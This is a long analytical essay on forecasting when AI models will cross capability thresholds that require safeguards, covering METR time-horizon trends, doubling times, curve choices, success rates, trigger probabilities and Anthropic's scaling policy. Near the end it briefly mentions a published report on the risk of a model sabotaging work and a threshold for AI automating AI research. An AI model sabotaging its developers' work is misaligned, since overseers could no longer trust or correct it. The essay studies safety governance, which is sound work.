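Ge and colleagues said that they wanted to show how fragile exponential forecasts are, not to offer a rigorous forecast of their own. They repeat this in the version for ICML, a leading machine learning conference, although its title, originally a question, is now the statement *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*. Their general point still holds, even though their curves failed, because no measurement taken before a plateau can rule one out. An S-curve with a ceiling of 400 hours is as compatible with today's data as one with a ceiling of five hours seemed to be in 2025.

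Of these shapes, only the S-curve can imply that a developer never has to start work on safeguards, because its ceiling can lie below the threshold. A slow exponential postpones the work but still requires it eventually. If the next model breaks through the ceiling, the developer can refit the S-curve with a slightly higher one, and repeat this until a model crosses the threshold. The developer could make each fit in good faith, and a peer-reviewed position paper supports the choice of shape. A developer that relies on a plateau should at least have to explain what will cause it, as Ge and colleagues tried to do, and what result would show that it isn't happening.

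### Bends that come from the scale

A bend in the curve could also come from how the time humans take on a task relates to its difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 METR tasks and 26 AI models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. They found that difficulty hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes, but rises steadily on either side of that range. Increasing the time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

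Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that time horizons have grown exponentially. But the longest tasks in their data take about 30 hours, and forecasting beyond that is risky because nobody knows how difficulty relates to human time there. If tasks of 30 to 167 hours are all about equally hard for an AI, a model that can do the shortest can soon do the longest, and the time horizon will rise rapidly through the whole range with no change in the pace of research. If difficulty rises steeply over the same range, the time horizon will grow slowly and look as if it were saturating. The running example's threshold lies in this unmeasured range. They think that their plot of difficulty against human time would reveal either pattern once someone builds the longer tasks, but a forecast has to be made before then.

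### How the doubling time changed

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) gave the first estimate, based on leading models from GPT-2, with a time horizon of 2 seconds, to o3, at 110 minutes. A straight line fitted to the logarithms of the time horizons gave a doubling time of 207 days, or about seven months, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days. This exponential curve fitted much better than linear growth or a hyperbola, which reaches infinity on a fixed date.

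Recent models already showed signs of a faster pace. The newest, o3, was well above the trend line, and a fit to models from 2024 alone gave a doubling time of 143 days. Kwa and colleagues estimated from the long-term trend that AI would reach a one-month time horizon in mid-2029. If the 2024–2025 pace continued, the date would be in 2027 or even late 2026. They had little confidence in that earlier estimate because it was based on only seven leading models.

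In January 2026 METR published new estimates based on more tasks. The doubling time over the whole period was 196 days, the same as on the old tasks. It was 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. The old tasks gave 165 and 109 days for the same periods, so part of the speed-up came from the change in tasks. The current figure, from Kinniment and colleagues, is about 3.6 months, or 110 days. This is longer than the January figure for models since 2024, but progress may not have slowed, because METR has changed its tasks again and in March corrected a mistake in its fitting.

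The table applies each of these doubling times to the running example.

| Models counted | Source | Doubling time | Crossing | Work starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to early 2025 | Kwa and colleagues | 207 days | in 17.9 months | in 8.9 months |
| From 2023 | METR, January 2026 | 131 days | in 11.3 months | in 2.3 months |
| From 2024 | METR, January 2026 | 89 days | in 7.7 months | 1.3 months ago |
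| Current figure | Kinniment and colleagues | about 110 days | in 9.5 months | in 2 weeks |

All four figures come from the same organisation, and the first was the standard estimate for most of 2025. A developer could still use it today and cite a well-known paper. At the usual rounded figure of seven months per doubling, its model will cross the threshold in 18.4 months, so it can wait 9.4 months before starting work on safeguards. If the true doubling time is 3.6 months, the model will cross the threshold at about the time that work starts. The developer will then finish at 18.4 months, about when it would have finished if it had waited for a test to show the crossing.

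### How errors grow with distance

An error of ΔD in the doubling time is added once for each remaining doubling, so with n doublings left before the threshold, the forecast crossing date is wrong by n × ΔD. The threshold in the running example is 2.63 doublings away, so a doubling time that is 3.4 months too long makes the forecast date 8.9 months too late. A threshold of 2,000 hours, a working year, is 6.2 doublings away, and the same error makes the date 21 months too late.

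If today's time horizon is really double the estimate, the forecast is late by one doubling time, whether the threshold is next year or next decade. Measuring the current model well therefore matters most for near thresholds, while the growth rate matters more for distant ones. A 10% error in the doubling time shifts the forecast as much as a factor-of-two error in the current time horizon only when the threshold is ten doublings away.

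Errors from choosing the wrong curve shape grow even faster, because the curve's growth rate drifts away from the true rate. In the four-curve reanalysis, the exponential and quadratic forecasts give dates 10 months apart for reaching a one-month time horizon, and 31 months apart for reaching 125 years, which some forecasters associate with fully automated coding.

A developer can limit the damage by repeating its forecast every month. Suppose it still believes in the seven-month doubling time but keeps measuring its newest model. It will start work when the crossing seems nine months away, which on its assumption is at about 68 hours. With a true doubling time of 3.6 months, its models will reach 68 hours in 4.8 months, and the safeguards will be 4.4 months late instead of 8.9. In general, when the developer keeps the wrong doubling time but updates everything else:

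delay = lead time × (1 − true doubling time ÷ assumed doubling time)

How late the safeguards are does not depend on how far away the threshold was at the start. They can never be late by more than the lead time, and halving the error in the doubling time helps at any distance. Repeated measurement therefore protects against an error in the growth rate, as long as someone can still measure the newest models. It does not help a developer whose S-curve levels off below the threshold, unless the developer also refits the curve.

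### Long windows and short ones

The main argument for a long window is that it reduces the effect of noise. Individual models fall above or below the trend for reasons that have little to do with the pace of progress, such as which tasks happen to suit them. When models come out at a steady rate, halving the window halves both the number of points and the span of time they cover, which raises the standard error of the growth rate by a factor of about 2.8. If a forecaster uses only seven models, one unusually good release at the end can make progress appear to accelerate dramatically.

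A short window also relies on METR's weakest data. In the January update, people had completed only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR estimated the length of the rest. Kwa's note includes a warning from a colleague, Tom Cunningham, that systematic errors in those estimates could distort the apparent acceleration of 2025. ErnestScribbler, whose robustness check found stable doubling times, noted one bias that couldn't be tested with the public data. If stronger engineers did the harder tasks, the recorded times for those tasks are too short compared with the rest, and the doubling time could be wrong. Such errors affect the long window less, because it spans task lengths from 2 seconds to many hours, so even a large error at one end barely changes the slope.

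Fast progress may also be temporary. *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year*, a post responding to the January update, calculated that time horizons were growing about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024. It attributed the faster growth to developers rapidly expanding reinforcement learning from a small base. Once that training takes up a sizable part of their computing power, it can't keep growing faster than the total, so the post expected the pace to drop in 2026 or 2027. This is a good reason to distrust a trend fitted to a short window, because it gives a specific cause and date for the slowdown. The drop hasn't come so far, since a doubling time of 3.6 months is still tenfold growth a year.

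The case for a short window is that the pace changed. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found a clear acceleration in several measures around the time reasoning models arrived in 2024. When the process behind the data has changed, older data make the estimate more precise but centre it on the wrong number. For example, the interval of 166 to 240 days in the 2025 study by Kwa and colleagues covered chance variation in the tasks and runs measured, but left out changes in the trend. They had warned that those changes accounted for most of their uncertainty, and every later estimate for models since 2023 has fallen outside the interval.

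The forecasts have been about as accurate as that history would suggest. In the running example, the crossing comes in September 2027. That agrees with the 2025 forecast from the short, seven-model window and is almost two years earlier than the long window's forecast of mid-2029. As late as January 2026, Kwa's note gave 2030 as the date implied by the long-run trend and listed that trend among the study's most important results.

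Over a single year the long window did much better. In January, Cotra calculated that the trend since 2019 implied a time horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. She raised her own median to 24 hours in case the recent pace was faster, with a middle range of about 15 to 40 hours. By March, after the 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6, she already thought this forecast far too cautious. Yet METR's November figure of up to 27 hours is close to her median and only about half a doubling above the trend. The comparison is rough, because METR's November tasks were harder than the ones she had in mind, but it fits the arithmetic above, since even a badly outdated growth rate can't produce a large error over less than two doublings.

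Epoch AI's evidence for the recent pace comes largely from programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and reinforcement learning works well. Epoch AI cautions that work whose results are harder to check may not have sped up as much. A developer whose threshold concerns biology would then have an honest reason to expect progress slower than METR's recent figure, though it would need data from biology to know how much slower.

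For a software threshold like the one in the running example, the recent pace is the better basis for a forecast. It has lasted for more than two years, and the developer needs it to hold for only another nine months. An analyst who uses the seven-month figure today is in effect predicting that progress will slow to half its current speed almost immediately. The argument about reinforcement learning could justify that prediction, but the analyst would have to make the argument, because a line fitted to data going back to 2019 does not account for it.

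## The capability measure and the models counted

Before fitting a curve, a forecaster has to choose what to measure and which models to measure it on. The running example starts from the current model's 50% time horizon. If the framework used the 80% time horizon instead, the same model, improving at the same pace, would cross the threshold a year later.

### All-or-nothing scores

Suppose a test consists of one task with ten steps, and a model passes only if it gets every step right. If the steps are independent and the model gets each one right with probability q, it passes with probability q¹⁰. Now let q rise by 0.1 with each new generation of models:

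| Generation | Accuracy per step | Score on the whole task |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.6% |
| 2 | 0.7 | 2.8% |
| 3 | 0.8 | 10.7% |

The framework requires safeguards at a score of 50%. An analyst who looks only at whole-task scores might draw a straight line through the last two, which reaches 50% in about five more generations. An analyst who tracks the steps calculates that q must reach 0.933, which is 1.3 generations away if the gains stay steady. With a new generation every six months, the first analyst expects the crossing in two and a half years and the second expects it in eight months. If the safeguards take nine months to build, the second forecast implies that they will be about a month late even if work starts now.

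Accuracy can't keep rising by 0.1 per generation, because it can't exceed 1. A more cautious analyst might assume that each generation removes a third of the remaining errors, as the last one did. That gives 2.7 generations, still only about half the straight-line forecast for whole-task scores. An exponential curve through the last two whole-task scores gives 1.2 generations, so the late date comes from combining an all-or-nothing score with a straight line.

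This effect is behind an older dispute about "emergent" abilities, which seem to appear suddenly as models grow. Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023 that the jumps might be an artifact of the chosen metric. According to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), scores such as exact match jump sharply, while the probability a model assigns to the right answer rises smoothly and predictably.

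Later work found that some jumps remain under smooth measures. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) rescored two large collections of exam questions using smooth measures, including the probability of the correct answer. Performance still rose sharply once the model's training error fell below a certain level. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), another survey, concludes that smooth measures remove only some of the jumps. A forecaster who switches to a smooth measure will therefore get more warning only in some cases.

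The threshold should usually still refer to the whole task, because a model that fails at step nine of a ten-step break-in has not broken in. The forecaster can predict the accuracy per step, q, and convert it to a whole-task score of q¹⁰. This requires a record of where each attempt failed, and it assumes that the steps are independent. A model that corrects its own mistakes will pass more often than q¹⁰ suggests.

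### The required success rate

METR also scores each attempt as a pass or a fail, but on tasks of many lengths. The curve it fits gives a model's chance of success on a task of length t as

P(success) = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^β)

where h is the 50% time horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Solving for t gives the time horizon at any success rate s:

time horizon at success rate s = h × (1/s − 1)^(1/β)

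At a 50% success rate, the bracket equals 1 and the time horizon is h. At 80%, the bracket is a quarter, and with β near 0.6 the time horizon is about a tenth of h. METR's corrected figures for Claude Opus 4.6 fit this, with time horizons of about 12 hours at 50% and 70 minutes at 80%.

If a long task were a chain of equally hard, independent steps, the 80% time horizon would be about a third of the 50% horizon. The real gap is wider because a task's length predicts its difficulty only imperfectly, so models fail some short tasks and complete some long ones.

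Raising the required success rate from 50% to s adds log2(s ÷ (1 − s)) ÷ β doublings to the wait. Requiring 80% adds 3.3 doublings, or 12 months at the current pace. The table assumes that time horizons double every 3.6 months at every success rate. METR reports very similar trends at 50% and 80%.

| Required success rate | Time horizon today | Crossing of 167 hours | Work on safeguards starts |
|---|---|---|---|
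| 20% | 272 hours | 2.5 months ago | 11.5 months ago |
| 50% | 27 hours | in 9.5 months | in 2 weeks |
| 80% | 2.7 hours | in 21.5 months | in 12.5 months |
| 90% | 42 minutes | in 28.5 months | in 19.5 months |

The right success rate depends on the harm. If the threshold is about AI replacing researchers, a high rate makes sense, since METR notes that some work is worth automating only at 98% or more. If it is about breaking into computers, 20% may be enough, because an attacker often loses little from a failed attempt.

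But retrying helps less than it might seem. Nguyen and Fithian found that when the same model ran the same task repeatedly, 83% of the sets of runs were all passes or all failures. If the runs had been independent, the figure would have been about 60%. A 20% success rate therefore mostly means that the model can do one task in five, so an attacker gains more by switching targets than by retrying the same one.

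A developer that required a 99% success rate might never find that a model had crossed the threshold. METR estimates that measuring a 99% time horizon would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of task lengths, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty. If 2% of the tasks were faulty, every model would score at most 98%, and its measured 99% time horizon would be zero.

Even the one-tenth ratio depends on how the analyst fits the curve. In March 2026 METR tried about a dozen ways of relating success to task length. The one that best predicted results on tasks left out of the fit gave every model the same β. Under that method, Opus 4.6's time horizons were roughly 8 hours 20 minutes at 50% success and 1 hour 36 minutes at 80%, a ratio of about one-fifth. Nguyen and Fithian later found that a shared β also did better on 11 of their 12 measures of accuracy. With a ratio of one-fifth,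 requiring 80% success delays the crossing by eight or nine months instead of twelve.

### Choices that change the level

METR wrote its March note after it found a mistake in its code. The fitting procedure penalised steep curves, which made every curve slightly too flat. For the strongest models, a flatter curve reaches 50% success at a longer task length, so fixing the mistake lowered recent time horizons by up to 20%.

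METR then checked other choices that a reasonable analyst could make. Alternative curves lowered the 50% time horizon of recent models by up to 35%. METR's curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, so when a model fails a few of them, the whole curve flattens, which raises the 50% time horizon. When METR edited the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task under 15 minutes, the model's 80% time horizon almost doubled, as one would expect, but its 50% time horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the edited results were strictly better.

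Leaving out the public tasks made the largest difference. About 15% of METR's tasks are public, and an analyst could reasonably worry that a model had seen them in training. Most models' results changed by only 5–10%, but Opus 4.6's result fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all of the drop came from a few machine learning research tasks in the RE-Bench set, including one that Opus 4.5 never passed and Opus 4.6 always passed. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR found no sign of memorisation in simple checks. METR suspects that Opus 4.6 is unusually good at this kind of work. An analyst who left those tasks out would probably be discarding real evidence of ability, even though the reason for doing so is defensible.

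METR's note also considered the large errors in the human times. About 80% of individual human attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length. The longest recorded times are the most likely to be too high, so the strongest models get too much credit for passing those tasks. METR's rough correction lowers the figure for Opus 4.6 by 25–40%, though METR warns against relying on the correction.

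Other choices raise the figures. ErnestScribbler found that counting failed human attempts, which METR ignores, raises time horizons by 28–47%. If a person gives up after six hours, that is evidence that the task takes longer. METR calculated that using the ordinary average of human times instead of the geometric mean would raise time horizons by about 25%. It also thinks top engineers would be faster than the professionals it hired, so using their times would lower the figures.

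METR and ErnestScribbler measured these effects on older tasks than those used for the 27-hour figure. The last column below shows how a change of the same size would affect the running example.

| Change | 50% time horizon | Crossing |
|---|---|---|
| Correcting the fitting mistake | up to 20% lower | up to 1.2 months later |
| Different curve for success against length | up to 35% lower | up to 2.2 months later |
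| Private tasks only (Opus 4.6) | 40% lower | 2.7 months later |
| Correcting for errors in human times (Opus 4.6) | 25–40% lower | 1.5–2.7 months later |
| Ordinary average of human times | about 25% higher | 1.2 months earlier |
| Counting failed human attempts | 28–47% higher | 1.3–2 months earlier |

These shifts are small next to the 12 months from changing the success rate. Models make up a 40% loss in time horizon in three-quarters of a doubling time. METR found that reasonable choices of analysis mostly kept results within its error bars, and it considers the selection of tasks a bigger source of uncertainty. In its January update, the upper end of the range for Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times with a larger set of tasks.

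Small shifts can add up, because most of the alternatives in METR's note change the result in the same direction. Using only private tasks and correcting for errors in human times lowers Opus 4.6's time horizon to 5 hours 20 minutes. A cut of that size would move the crossing in the running example 4.2 months later.

A change that lowers only the newest model's measured capability also lowers the measured growth rate, and the slower growth delays the projected crossing more than the lower starting point does, as the arithmetic of doubling times showed. Suppose an analyst estimates growth from two models released a year apart and marks the newer one down by 40%. The doubling time rises from 3.6 to 4.6 months, and the crossing moves from 9.5 months away to 15.6. METR's trend uses many more models, so the effect on it would be much smaller.

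### Tests and real work

The choice of what kind of work to measure has a larger effect. Time horizons differ 40- to 100-fold between software and using a computer by sight, which equals 19 to 24 months at the running example's pace. The measure also doesn't work for some tasks. Nguyen and Fithian recall METR's finding that on video tasks, the time a person needs poorly predicts whether an AI will succeed. A developer whose framework has a threshold in biology would need to show that human time predicts success there before using a time horizon.

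Real work may also differ from tests in the same field. METR's tasks are self-contained, and a computer can score them. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons estimated from benchmarks with figures that OpenAI and Google released about their internal work. At 80% success, the benchmark-based horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. If the developer in the running example required 80% success on real work, a factor of 33 would add another 18 months, putting the crossing more than three years away.

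Naam's ratios are rough. The benchmark side is an estimate from a capability index, a single score computed from a model's results on many tests, and critics have questioned whether the index suits this purpose. Critics also raised the issue of impossible tasks, since no model could reach 80% on the requests inside a company if more than a fifth of them were impossible.

Still, the direction of the gap is believable. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two with the highest scores on Epoch AI's capability index, met the standard it expects of an employee. Models could therefore reach a threshold written as an index score and one written as "does the job of a research assistant" at very different times, even if the people who wrote the two thought they were equivalent.

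The choice of measure can also determine whether progress seems to be speeding up. Epoch AI found the recent acceleration in three measures but not in a fourth, a machine learning test called WeirdML V2. Models take that test without external tools, a setup that developers have not focused on in recent training. The result is weak evidence against acceleration, because Epoch AI had only about a year of results from before reasoning models. But a developer that wanted to assume steady growth could still cite it.

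For a threshold about automating research, evidence from real research work deserves more weight than a benchmark. For a threshold about finding security flaws, a benchmark may better reflect the danger, since an attacker can also check automatically whether an attack worked. Under several proposals, all developers would report a common measure. This would make their forecast dates comparable but would not determine which measure suits each danger.

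### Comparing models with people

METR's 50% success threshold is arbitrary, and people don't reach it on tasks of every length either. METR's records imply that the professionals it hired had a 50% time horizon of only 98 minutes. This is possible because METR bases a task's length on how long it took the people who finished it, and many did not finish. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?*, a post that reanalyses these records, proposes measuring instead the longest task at which a model is still more reliable than METR's professionals.

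On a chart of success against task length, this is the point where the model's curve crosses the human one. If h₀ and β₀ are the human values of h and β, the crossing point H is given by

log H = (β log h − β₀ log h₀) ÷ (β − β₀)

GPT-5 was more reliable than the professionals on tasks of up to about 4.5 hours, roughly twice its 50% time horizon. By this measure, time horizons had been doubling every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for METR's measure over the same period. The post extrapolated both trends to a one-month time horizon, which would arrive in December 2026 with the human comparison and in November 2030 with METR's measure. It seems to count all 720 hours in a month. In the running example, a 1.9-month doubling time from the same starting point would put the crossing five months away, and the developer would already be four months late.

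The argument for the measure is that a 50% success threshold is too high for very long tasks. Extending METR's human curve to month-long tasks gives a success rate of about 3% for the professionals it is based on, so a model could do far better than them and still miss the threshold. This matters most where the danger is that AI can replace people.

But METR puts little weight on its human success rates. The people it hired had weak incentives to finish long tasks, and METR says they often failed for reasons unrelated to the task. The conclusion that people succeed at month-long projects 3% of the time is also odd, since companies routinely finish such projects. The human curve comes from tasks that take less than a day, and nobody has tested it on month-long tasks.

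The measure is also extremely unstable, because as a model's β approaches the human value, the denominator in the formula goes to zero and H goes to infinity. On the scale used here, β was about 0.55 for the people, 0.84 for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and 0.58 for Claude Opus 4.5. This gave Codex-Max a human-relative time horizon of 440 minutes. Opus 4.5, whose results METR published a month later, had a horizon of 444 billion minutes, or more than 800,000 years. The post warns against taking that number seriously. If well-motivated professionals would have succeeded on 50% of 16-hour tasks, instead of the 22% that METR's curve gives, the figure for Opus 4.5 drops to 35.9 minutes, slightly below the figure for Codex-Max under the same assumption.

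A model can score higher on this measure by getting worse at easy tasks, because failing them flattens its curve. A commenter on the post suspected that this explained part of Opus 4.5's result, and according to the post, the model was a bit less reliable than its predecessors on short tasks.

The measure is too unstable to use as a forecast trigger, at least with the present human data. It went from well below 167 hours to far above it between one model and the next, which leaves no time to build safeguards. It is also easy to abuse in either direction, because the result depends on how capable the human professionals are assumed to be. The post's broader complaint is still fair, and the comparison would be worth making with better human data.

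### Which models count

A trend also depends on its reference models, the ones whose results the forecaster counts. The 27-hour figure from Kinniment and colleagues covers public models. METR warns that its published results are an incomplete record of the most capable models, because it has limited capacity and skips some releases. In the months after May 2026, its page listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among the models without a time horizon. A developer that uses METR's data will have the same gaps in its forecast, and one that uses its own data has to make four choices.

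A developer can base its forecast on its own models alone or on those of the whole industry. Its own best model can't be ahead of the industry's best, so counting only its own usually gives a later date. A developer three months behind the leader would get 12.5 months in the running example instead of 9.5. A company that is catching up fast can get an earlier date instead. If its best model is at 15 hours but its time horizon has been doubling every 2.5 months, its own trend gives 8.7 months. A company's own results are the natural basis for deciding when its models need safeguards, but they may cover only four or five models, which is too few for a reliable growth rate. Anthropic has a rule on which models count, which affects how its published figures should be read.

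The choice between released and internal models is simpler, because internal models come first. If a developer finishes its models three months before releasing them and its best released model is at 27 hours, its best internal model is already at about 48. That model will have a successor at 167 hours in 6.5 months, so work on the safeguards should have started two and a half months ago. Counting only released models gives a later date. It also leaves out the period when an unreleased model can already do harm, as in the Hugging Face breach. A constant gap between completion and release doesn't change the measured growth rate, but if developers start holding models back for longer, released models will appear to improve more slowly than internal ones do. Outsiders can check only released models, so the internal trend, which is more relevant, is harder to audit.

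Developers also release small, cheap models that are not meant to set records. Including them lowers the trend and gives a later forecast date. If the typical model has half the record-holder's time horizon, the delay is one doubling time, or 3.6 months. If the share of small models grows over time, the trend also flattens, which lengthens the delay.

A threshold concerns the most capable model, so record-setters are the better guide, even though a record can be partly luck. If two models are equally capable and METR's usual factor of two in each direction is a 95% range, the higher of the two measurements will typically be about 20% too high, which brings the forecast crossing forward by a month. Averaging in models that nobody expected to be dangerous causes a much larger error.

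The last choice is how much effort to put into testing. A model's score depends on its scaffold (the software that gives it tools and runs it step by step) and on how much text it may generate. METR picks a scaffold for each model on a small set of practice tasks, fixes problems that cause spurious failures, and checks whether the text limit was large enough for the model to do the tasks. A developer that tested with default settings would skip most of this and get a lower score and a later forecast date. If careful settings raised the time horizon by half, leaving them out would delay the forecast crossing by about two months. Attackers will look for the best settings, so a safety forecast should use them too.

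The settings also need to be equally good for old and new models. Testers have had the least time to learn to use the newest model. If last year's model were tested with good settings and this year's were not, the newest result would be a third too low. An analyst who measured growth between those two models would get a doubling time of 4.4 months instead of 3.6 and would put the crossing 14 months away, even if everyone had simply run the tests they had time for.

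## How probable a crossing must be before safeguards start

Each choice of curve, data or measure changes the predicted crossing date. A forecaster who is honest about the uncertainty will give a range of dates, some more likely than others, so a forecast trigger also needs a trigger probability, which is how likely a crossing within the lead time must be before the developer has to start work on safeguards. With the same forecast, a developer that must act at a 10% chance will start long before one that may wait until the chance reaches 90%.

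### One forecast, several starting dates

In the running example, the predicted crossing is 9.5 months away and the safeguards take 9 months. Suppose the forecaster's uncertainty follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) centered on that prediction, with a standard deviation of 4 months. The crossing then has about a two-thirds chance of coming between 5.5 and 13.5 months from now, and a 45% chance of coming before the safeguards are ready, even if work on them starts today.

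The 4-month figure is invented, but known sources of error add up to nearly as much. METR's estimate of the current time horizon is usually uncertain by a factor of two. If that is a 95% range, it contributes a standard deviation of 1.8 months. An uncertainty of one month in the doubling time contributes another 2.6 months, because the threshold is 2.63 doublings away. If the two errors are independent, they combine to 3.2 months. The possibility that growth isn't exponential widens the range further.

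With a normal distribution, the starting date is easy to calculate:

months until work starts = mean crossing date − lead time + z × standard deviation

Here z is the number of standard deviations above the mean at which the cumulative probability reaches the trigger probability. It is −1.28 for 10%, 0 for 50% and 1.28 for 90%.

| Trigger probability | Work on safeguards starts | Time horizon when work starts |
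|---|---|---|
| 2% | 7.7 months ago | 6 hours |
| 10% | 4.6 months ago | 11 hours |
| 25% | 2.2 months ago | 18 hours |
| 50% | in 2 weeks | 29.5 hours |
| 90% | in 5.6 months | 79 hours |

The dates in the past assume that the forecaster was as uncertain then as now. But the threshold was more doublings away, so the range was probably wider, and the work would have started even earlier at the low trigger probabilities.

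The trigger probability is also the chance that the safeguards will be late. If work starts on the day a crossing within the lead time becomes 10% likely, the model has a 10% chance of crossing before the safeguards are ready. With a 50% trigger, the safeguards are late half the time, even though 50% sounds neutral. With a 90% trigger, they are late by an average of 5.3 months, and the model has a 17% chance of crossing before anyone has started work.

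### What wider uncertainty does

The standard deviation is multiplied by z in the formula, so its effect depends on which side of 50% the trigger probability lies.

| Trigger probability | Standard deviation 2 months | 4 months | 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.1 months ago | 4.6 months ago | 7.2 months ago |
| 50% | in 2 weeks | in 2 weeks | in 2 weeks |
| 90% | in 3.1 months | in 5.6 months | in 8.2 months |

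When the required probability is below 50%, more uncertainty starts the safeguards earlier, because it makes an early crossing more likely. Above 50%, it starts them later, because the forecaster takes longer to become confident. A developer that wants to delay can therefore understate its uncertainty under a 10% rule or overstate it under a 90% rule. In this example, shifting the standard deviation by two months this way delays the safeguards by about two and a half months under either rule.

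A developer can make a forecast's uncertainty look narrower or wider without lying. An analyst who counts only METR's error on the current time horizon and the same proportional statistical error in the growth rate that Kwa and colleagues reported in 2025 gets a standard deviation of almost exactly 2 months. This is a normal way to report uncertainty, but it leaves out changes in the trend. Under a 90% rule, the same developer could widen the forecast by citing every real, unresolved dispute about which curves and measures to use.

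The effect is larger if progress might level off below the threshold. Suppose the forecaster gives this a 20% chance and keeps the same bell curve for the other 80%. Under a 10% trigger, the starting date moves by only half a month, to 4.1 months ago. Under a 50% trigger, it moves from two weeks away to 1.8 months away. A 90% trigger never fires, because the probability of a crossing never rises above 80%. With a high trigger probability, a modest doubt about the trend can therefore block the safeguards until the forecaster drops it. A low trigger probability makes the argument about S-curves much less important.

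### Who has to show what

A rule can require safeguards unless the developer shows that a crossing is still far off, or only once someone shows that a crossing is near. Suppose both versions demand 95% confidence, meaning that the whole 95% range of dates must fall after the lead time ends in the first version and before it ends in the second. In the running example, that range is 1.7 to 17.3 months from now.

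The first version lets the developer wait only while the early end of the range is more than nine months away, so work should have started 7.3 months ago. Under the second, work starts once the late end is less than nine months away, which will happen in 8.3 months. By then there will be a 39% chance that the model has already crossed. Changing the burden of proof moves the start by more than 15 months, with the same data and standard of confidence. In effect, work starts when the probability of a crossing within nine months reaches 2.5% under the first version and 97.5% under the second.

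The same choice comes up in tests of existing models. In *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) describe two standards a developer could use when measuring how much a model helps an attacker. The developer could check that the average estimate is below the threshold, or that the upper end of the confidence interval is. Raman and colleagues think an interval that overlaps the threshold should lead to more testing with a larger sample, and that developers should have to demonstrate safety.

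The burden of proof also affects how much a developer gains from better tests. A developer that must show its model is below the threshold has to pay for safeguards when results are ambiguous, so it has a reason to fund better tests. If others must show that the model is above the threshold, the developer can postpone that expense while results remain ambiguous.

Anthropic adopted the first kind of burden in October 2024, when its policy began to require an affirmative case that models were far enough from the thresholds. It later tested Claude Sonnet 3.7 and found that the model didn't need ASL-3 safeguards, but prepared them anyway because it saw a growing risk that its next models would need them. It switched them on with the next model, Claude Opus 4. This amounts to acting on a fairly low trigger probability, though Anthropic never stated a number.

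Ruling out a crossing becomes harder as models approach a threshold. In February 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 was below its threshold for automating AI research, but said that "confidently ruling out" a crossing was becoming increasingly difficult and required more subjective assessments than it would like. It still published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, as it had promised to do for models that capable.

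The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) words the research threshold differently. One way to meet it is for the company to determine that it "observe[s] or expect[s]" AI capabilities to improve at double the earlier rate, and that it is "plausible" that automated research is a substantial cause. The policy gives no probability for "expect", which suggests more than 50%, or for "plausible", which could mean 10%. This wording also reverses the burden of proof, since the threshold counts as unmet until the company determines otherwise.

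*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's estimate that capabilities at Anthropic were improving at about twice their earlier pace, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. That estimate is almost exactly at the threshold, so anyone who had to show that the figure was below two, or that it was above two, would fail. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) adds that much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations.

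Anthropic's public report in August said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version gave a central estimate just under two and called a figure above two plausible. Both can be true, but only the private version would help a reader who wanted safeguards to start at a 10% probability of crossing. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but found it plausible that the July models had already crossed the threshold. METR's Ajeya Cotra went further in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026). She compared METR's findings with the policy's wording and concluded that Anthropic seemed to have already crossed the threshold.

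A few days later, on November 10, Anthropic declared the threshold met. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the company's explanation that it relied on what it expects from future models rather than on what it had observed from current ones. According to a document dated November 9, Anthropic's newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". If the policy had used only the word "observe", Anthropic could have kept waiting.

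A developer that asks its own experts for probabilities may still get answers too coarse to decide whether safeguards should start. The lowest option in a survey of Anthropic's staff was "<50%", which covers both a 40% chance and a 1% chance.

### Deriving the number from costs and losses

Weather forecasters have a standard method for deciding when a warning justifies action, called the cost-loss rule. Palmer and Richardson (2014), in *Decisions, decisions…!*, explain it with a user who can pay a cost, C, to avoid a loss. Call the avoidable loss A, and the probability of the bad event P. Someone who acts pays C for certain. Someone who doesn't act loses P × A on average. Acting is therefore cheaper on average when

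P × A > C, or P > C ÷ A

The trigger probability should equal the cost of acting divided by the loss that acting would avoid. If protection costs a tenth of the loss, it is worth buying whenever the event is more than 10% likely. The same forecast can therefore justify different actions. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) gives the example of a 30% chance of a fault, which justifies a review that costs 20% of the loss it would prevent but not one that costs 40%.

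For safeguards, the decision is whether to start this month or next month. C is the cost of having the safeguards one month sooner, and A is the harm from running a model above the threshold without them for one more month. Waiting adds such a month only if the model crosses the threshold before the safeguards are ready. The forecast trigger already measures the probability of that, so the rule applies directly.

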